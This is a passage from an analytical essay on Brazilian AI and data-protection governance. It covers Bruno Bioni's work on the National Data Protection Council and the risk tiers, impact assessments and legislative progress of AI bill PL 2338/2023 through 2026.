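Other countries managed without such a forum. Faulhaber said that Japan's government imposed the block, while individual operators in Europe and the United States achieved similar results on their own. Comcast started in 2003. He thought an order from above would have worked badly in Brazil, with its roughly 2,000 internet providers and 40 telecoms companies. That may be right, but the Brazilian operators waited for Anatel's backing before they acted, so discussion in the forum was not enough without the state's support.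 Faulhaber thought the process would have ended much sooner if technical arguments had been enough to persuade everyone.

CGI.br also had advantages that few forums share: its own security engineers, a seat for each of the main sectors, and the patience to meet monthly. The case supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a forum with independent evidence can overcome companies' objections when regulators back it and the companies have little to lose.

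### The National Data Protection Council

The LGPD created a forum for data protection, the National Data Protection Council, which resembles CGI.br in its mixed membership. The council has 23 members from government and society, but it is purely advisory. Its main tasks are to propose guidelines for a national data protection policy and to report each year on how the government carries that policy out.

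Bioni's public note of June 2023 describes his first term on the council, which began in August 2021. The members did not meet until November, and then could not agree on rules of procedure that the President's office had drafted. Bioni and a private-sector member led several informal meetings to write an alternative, which most members supported. The final rules, settled in March 2022, adopted only part of it. They gave members the right to put items on the agenda and call in outside experts, but only the council's president could convene a meeting. They also left out a proposed chapter on transparency, which would have provided for public consultations and open, broadcast meetings.

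The president's power over meetings became a problem after the change of government. Nobody had appointed a new council president or new government members, so the remaining members could not meet. When Bioni wrote his note, the council had not met since December 2022. By his count, his two-year term had amounted to almost nine working months, and the council had made no significant progress on its main tasks.

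When the council did meet, it could at least make its views public. In 2022 a provisional measure turned the ANPD into an autonomous public body, and members of Congress tried to use the measure to amend other parts of the LGPD. The council publicly urged Congress to confine itself to the authority's structure and leave the rest to ordinary bills. In a debate on children's data, Bioni and others persuaded the council to hear two experts with different views before it decided. The majority then concluded that organisations could rely on any of the LGPD's legal bases to process children's data, and Bioni recorded his dissent.

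Bioni published the note, an account of his own conduct, while seeking reappointment, so it is a candidate's version of events, though it includes several defeats. He won a second term in July 2024 with the support of 30 organisations. His new programme proposed changes to the council's rules and two public consultations on the national policy, one on its themes and one on the draft text. Because the council had been almost entirely white, he and Data Privacy Brasil promised to support a Black candidate for the next term, in 2026.

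## How Bioni applies accountability to AI

In a 2019 essay written before he joined the council, Bioni and his co-author, Luciano, asked whether data protection laws were the entry point for regulating AI. They approached the question through the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious possible harm before the evidence is complete.

The LGPD is a plausible entry point because it already covers software that uses personal data to judge people, such as the bank's fraud model. But it applies only to personal data, and software that controls traffic lights or a water supply can injure people without using any data about them.

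Precaution reappears in the AI bill that Bioni helped to draft, Pacheco's *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (2023). Under article 24, § 2, a company assessing a system that may have irreversible effects must also consider incipient, incomplete or speculative evidence. If a small early study suggested that software for ranking emergency calls put some heart attacks too low, the supplier could not ignore it just because the sample was small. The clause resembles the essay's theme, but the bill was a collective work and does not record who proposed each provision.

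### The commission of jurists

The Chamber of Deputies had passed a different AI bill, PL 21/2020, in September 2021. It had only 16 articles, mostly principles. Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023), in *Temas centrais de regulação de IA*, object that it defined an AI impact report without setting out the report's aims, deadlines or minimum contents. Bioni had also criticised the process in a November 2021 podcast, saying the Chamber could have held public consultations as well as hearings, which would have let more people take part.

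In February 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a commission of 18 jurists to draft a replacement. Cueva chaired it, Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur, and Bioni was a member. The commission heard more than 70 experts, by Pacheco's count, and received 102 written submissions. It delivered a draft of 45 articles in December 2022, and Pacheco introduced it as PL 2338/2023 the following May.

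In its statement of reasons, which Bioni and his co-authors quote, the commission says that companies should render accounts and that the law should reward those that manage their risks effectively and in good faith. It also says the law should impose heavy duties so that individuals and society can scrutinise AI.

All three ideas are in Bioni's 2022 book, so the passage may summarize it, but that is only an inference. Mendes wanted much the same things, and told senators in 2023 that AI systems must be accountable and that people must be able to understand the criteria used to judge them. The 2023 paper is better evidence of the book's influence because it cites the book when describing impact assessments as a preventive tool that opens a technology to public scrutiny.

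### Who decides which risks are acceptable

The 2023 paper compares Brazil's AI bills with foreign laws, bills and guidelines. It uses the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski's typology of four ways to regulate risk. Regulators can calculate risk numerically and set an acceptable level, as American agencies did for health and safety from the 1960s. They can require a study of a project and publish it for discussion, as American environmental law does. They can score companies by risk and concentrate inspections on the riskiest, an approach that began in Britain. Or they can leave companies to manage their own risks, with penalties as the incentive.

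Bioni and colleagues find a mixture in PL 2338/2023 and classify it, like most AI proposals, as co-regulation, in which the state and companies share the work. They want a version with strong "democratic oversight", Kaminski's second type, because experts cannot settle every question about risk. For example, a statistician can measure how much more often a recruitment program rejects women, but cannot decide for everyone how large a gap is tolerable.

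Their model is Brazilian environmental law. Civil society has seats on environmental councils that can make rules, and the public can speak at hearings on environmental impact studies.

The bill falls well short of that model. Its authority must hold a public consultation and hearing before it issues rules, but the only permanent forum in the bill is for public bodies. Civil society gets no seat with rule-making power, and the experience of the National Data Protection Council suggests even a seat achieves little if the body is purely advisory. Bioni and colleagues recognize part of this problem when they call the bill too reactive and say it lacks both a forward-looking chapter and institutions that bring the different sectors together.

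### A CV filter and a chatbot

Bioni gave senators a simple example of why duties should rise with risk. One AI system screens CVs, which affects people's access to work, while another runs a chatbot on a website. Developers may have trained both with the same technical parameters, but the two systems' mistakes have different consequences for people.

PL 2338/2023 bans a few uses as excessively risky, such as software that exploits children's vulnerabilities to make them harm themselves. It lists 14 high-risk areas, including recruitment, credit scoring, medical uses and criminal investigation. All other uses fall into a residual category. The table applies the 2023 text to Bioni's two examples, assuming that the chatbot only answers routine questions.

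| | CV filter | Website chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary risk assessment | Supplier must do one before launch | Supplier must do one before launch |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Compulsory, and shared with the authority | Only if the authority orders one |
| Internal controls | Basic controls plus operating logs, accuracy tests, bias checks and human oversight | Basic controls on transparency, data and security |
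| Rights of the person affected | Notice, explanation, non-discrimination, and a right to contest the result and ask for human review | Notice, explanation and non-discrimination |
| Liability for harm | Strict | Fault, which the law presumes |

The fourth row combines risk-based and rights-based regulation. Under the first, a company's duties depend on how dangerous its system is. Under the second, people have certain protections because a system affects them, however low its risk. Bioni and colleagues defend the combination, arguing that risk classification should reinforce rights and never deprive them of substance.

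An applicant could ask why the filter rejected her, and the company would have 15 days to explain, with one possible 15-day extension. She could then contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. If the company proved human review impossible, it would still have to reconsider her case by some other effective means.

Her right to contest depends on how much the decision affects her, not on the official risk category. The supplier classifies its own system and has an incentive to choose the lighter category, but she would keep her rights even if it wrongly recorded the filter as low-risk.

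The bill also improves on the LGPD, which largely leaves organisations to judge their own risk. A supplier that decides its system is not high-risk must keep a record of how it reached that conclusion. The authority can reclassify the system and punish a false or incomplete assessment. This check works only if the authority reviews these assessments, and the bill does not require suppliers to submit them for systems they consider low-risk.

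General-purpose models are harder to fit into this scheme. A company that sells a large language model may not know whether its customers will use it to run chatbots or screen CVs, so it cannot tell which column of the table applies. Bioni and colleagues admit that such models challenge any regulation based on context. The bill partly addresses the problem by requiring suppliers of general-purpose systems to include the intended uses in their preliminary assessment, and by requiring impact assessments to cover reasonably foreseeable risks as well as known ones. They also cite the European Parliament's 2023 proposal, which would have made companies along the supply chain cooperate. This seems more useful, since the model's developer and the recruiter each know things that the other does not.

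### Impact assessments that outsiders can use

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of an AI system's possible effects on people and the measures taken to limit harm. The bill requires at least four steps: preparing, identifying the risks, reducing them, and monitoring afterwards.

For the CV filter, the assessors would first establish what the system is for and whom it affects. They would then estimate how likely each harm is, how many applicants it could affect, how serious it would be, and how hard it would be to repair. If tests showed that the filter gave lower scores to people with career breaks, which would disadvantage many mothers, the company might remove that factor and test again. It would have to record and justify any remaining risk, and repeat the assessment throughout the system's life.

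The bill also requires the assessment to record the system's benefits. A Council of Europe committee, whose work the paper discusses, recommended first identifying possible violations of rights and only later deciding whether the benefits justify going ahead. The committee's order is safer because a company that weighs the time its filter saves while it is still looking for discrimination may stop looking too soon.

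Bioni and colleagues say the law should set "a floor and not a ceiling" for these assessments. They base this on the experience with the LGPD's impact report, which has been hard to put into practice because the LGPD specifies so little about its contents and method. They add three conditions for the assessment to work as a tool of accountability.

The first is publicity. Neither the LGPD nor the European data protection regulation requires a company to publish its impact report. PL 2338/2023 would make the conclusions of every algorithmic impact assessment public, including the system's purpose, the measures against risk and the risk that remains. The authority would put the public documents in an open database. Unions and consumer groups could search it for systems that affect their members, and suppliers could learn from each other's assessments.

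This partly answers Waldman's complaint about paperwork, because outsiders could at least dispute a company's conclusions. But the bill protects trade secrets and guarantees publication only of the conclusions. A union could read that the CV filter's remaining risk was low but have no test results to check this against. The paper cites Kaminski, who doubts that companies will really reduce risks if the core of the assessment stays internal.

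The second condition is that affected people take part. Bioni and colleagues borrow the disability rights movement's slogan, "nothing about us without us". They want companies to give participants preliminary documents so that participants can make their own assessment. They also want companies to record participants' suggestions so that others can later check whether the companies acted on them. They argue that people exposed to a system can identify harms that its developers miss. For example, an applicant who uses a screen reader may notice that a timed online test will exclude her.

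On this point the bill is weaker than the principle. The authority "may" require affected groups to take part in the original assessment, while public participation is compulsory when the company updates it. According to the paper's comparison, the bill provides for participation only at the update stage and does not define who should be involved. Rejected applicants might therefore have no guaranteed hearing until the filter had been in use for a year. Public bodies, by contrast, must hold a consultation and a hearing before they use a high-risk system.

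The paper describes foreign proposals for firmer rules. The European Parliament's version of the AI Act would have given representatives of affected groups six weeks to respond, though it exempted small and medium-sized companies. A bill in Washington State would have made public agencies submit a report on each automated decision system, open it to public comment for at least 30 days, and get approval before using the system.

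As a third condition, Bioni and colleagues want assessments to cover harm to social rights, such as those connected with work and the environment. They find that most assessments concentrate on individual rights. Suppose a warehouse uses AI to set shifts. Each worker's schedule might be lawful and accurate, while the system as a whole makes everyone's hours unpredictable and weakens the union. An assessment of each worker separately could miss this. The bill lists labour rights and environmental protection among its foundations, but does not expressly include them in what an assessment must examine. Bioni and colleagues call the bill "timid" on this point compared with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

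The paper describes the bill as affirming a right and duty of "co-deliberation" about acceptable AI risks, a term Bioni also uses for joint decisions about data. This is a generous description of the 2023 text, which firmly guarantees people a say before the decision only for high-risk systems in the public sector.

### Principles or procedures

Critics of detailed AI legislation prefer a short law of broad principles, which is roughly the approach PL 21/2020 took. They argue that a statute listing high-risk uses and prescribing assessments reflects the technology of the year Congress wrote it, while a ban on discrimination applies to any technology.

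The Senate discussed the question at a hearing on 17 October 2023, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023). Senator Marcos Pontes, who opened the session, warned against a very restrictive law that would be out of date the day after its publication. Fabricio da Mota Alves, another member of the commission of jurists, said he kept hearing calls for a law of principles, which he found odd because the commission's draft already contained principles. He also thought vague rules left a dangerous amount of room for interpretation.

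Bioni replied that a law with a minimum of procedure is still a law of principles, and that including such procedure means taking those principles seriously. He said a principle of non-discrimination would achieve nothing without rights to explanation and transparency, or without impact assessments. This step, called proceduralisation, turns a principle into defined duties and rights. If the law stated only the principle, the rejected applicant might be unable to prove discrimination, because she would not know that software had rejected her, what it had measured, or whom to ask.

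He also denied that the bill would freeze the technology. The authority could add uses to the excessive-risk and high-risk lists after a public consultation, a hearing and a study of the likely effects. Bioni said companies, civil society and academics would have to be involved in any reclassification, which would make it harder for one group to capture the regulator.

His reply works well against a law like PL 21/2020, which named an impact report without specifying its contents, but it does not settle how much procedure is enough. People can agree on a "minimum" and still disagree about whether it includes a public database or an outside auditor. The bill leaves several of these questions to the authority, including how often companies must update their assessments and when outsiders must carry them out. This keeps the law flexible, but it also exposes the bill to Bioni's criticism, because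 a right to participate is still close to a mere principle until it is regulated.

Bioni also compared innovation to a marathon rather than a 100-metre sprint. He said that without basic guarantees, people would lose trust in the technology and in the transactions that depend on it. This is plausible for hiring or medicine, where one scandal can discredit a whole class of products. But he offered no evidence for it at the hearing, and people often use services they do not much trust.

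Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur, complained that he had heard many warnings about the draft but no concrete proposals to change it. He described a recent conversation with a critic who objected to the report but could not say what should replace it. Bioni asked the senators to treat the bill as a starting point. He recalled that the LGPD had made progress once companies, civil society and academics agreed on a draft to improve.

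### An account from the regulator

Bioni told the senators that the bill could be improved by specifying how the future regulator must account for its work, which would benefit companies as well as civil society. This follows from the rule in his book on data protection that whoever has the power to decide must account for their decisions, although he did not mention the book at the hearing.

The 2023 text already had some of these duties. The authority would have to consult the public on new rules, publish in advance its method for calculating penalties, and write an annual report on its activities. But the bill does not specify who should receive the report or what anyone could do if it was inadequate.

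Bioni also rejected the idea that a central authority would compete with sector regulators. He wanted one body with an overview of AI to set common minimum standards, which the health or banking regulator could then raise to suit its own field. The bill follows this hybrid design, as Mendes explained at the same hearing. Under this design, a patient harmed by diagnostic software might find that the AI authority and the health regulator each considered the other responsible for the case, a risk Bioni did not discuss.

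### From the Senate to the Chamber

The Senate changed the bill before passing it, so the articles and gaps described above are from the 2023 version. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the special committee received almost 200 amendments and approved a text after a deal between the party groups. The full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. The Senate text still classifies AI systems by risk, based on their effects on human life and fundamental rights, and sets different rules for each level. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*.

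The bill went to a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, according to the Chamber's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025). Canziani had written the version of PL 21/2020 that the Chamber passed in 2021, the main Brazilian example of a principles-based law.

The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025. Bioni's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, summarised them in a report (2025) and also sent the committee its own recommendations, *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025).

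The design of the regulator was still under discussion in 2026. The 2023 bill only told the Executive to designate an authority. By May 2026, a companion bill from the Executive proposed a national system for AI regulation and governance, according to a commentary in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026). That bill would be a natural place for the duties Bioni wanted the regulator to have.

By the middle of 2026, the Chamber had not settled on its own text. On 9 June its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). Motta also wanted to reach an understanding with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Ribeiro was still the bill's rapporteur on 25 August, during an election campaign, when PB Agora reported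 his view that Brazil must not miss its opportunity in the digital economy (*Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026).
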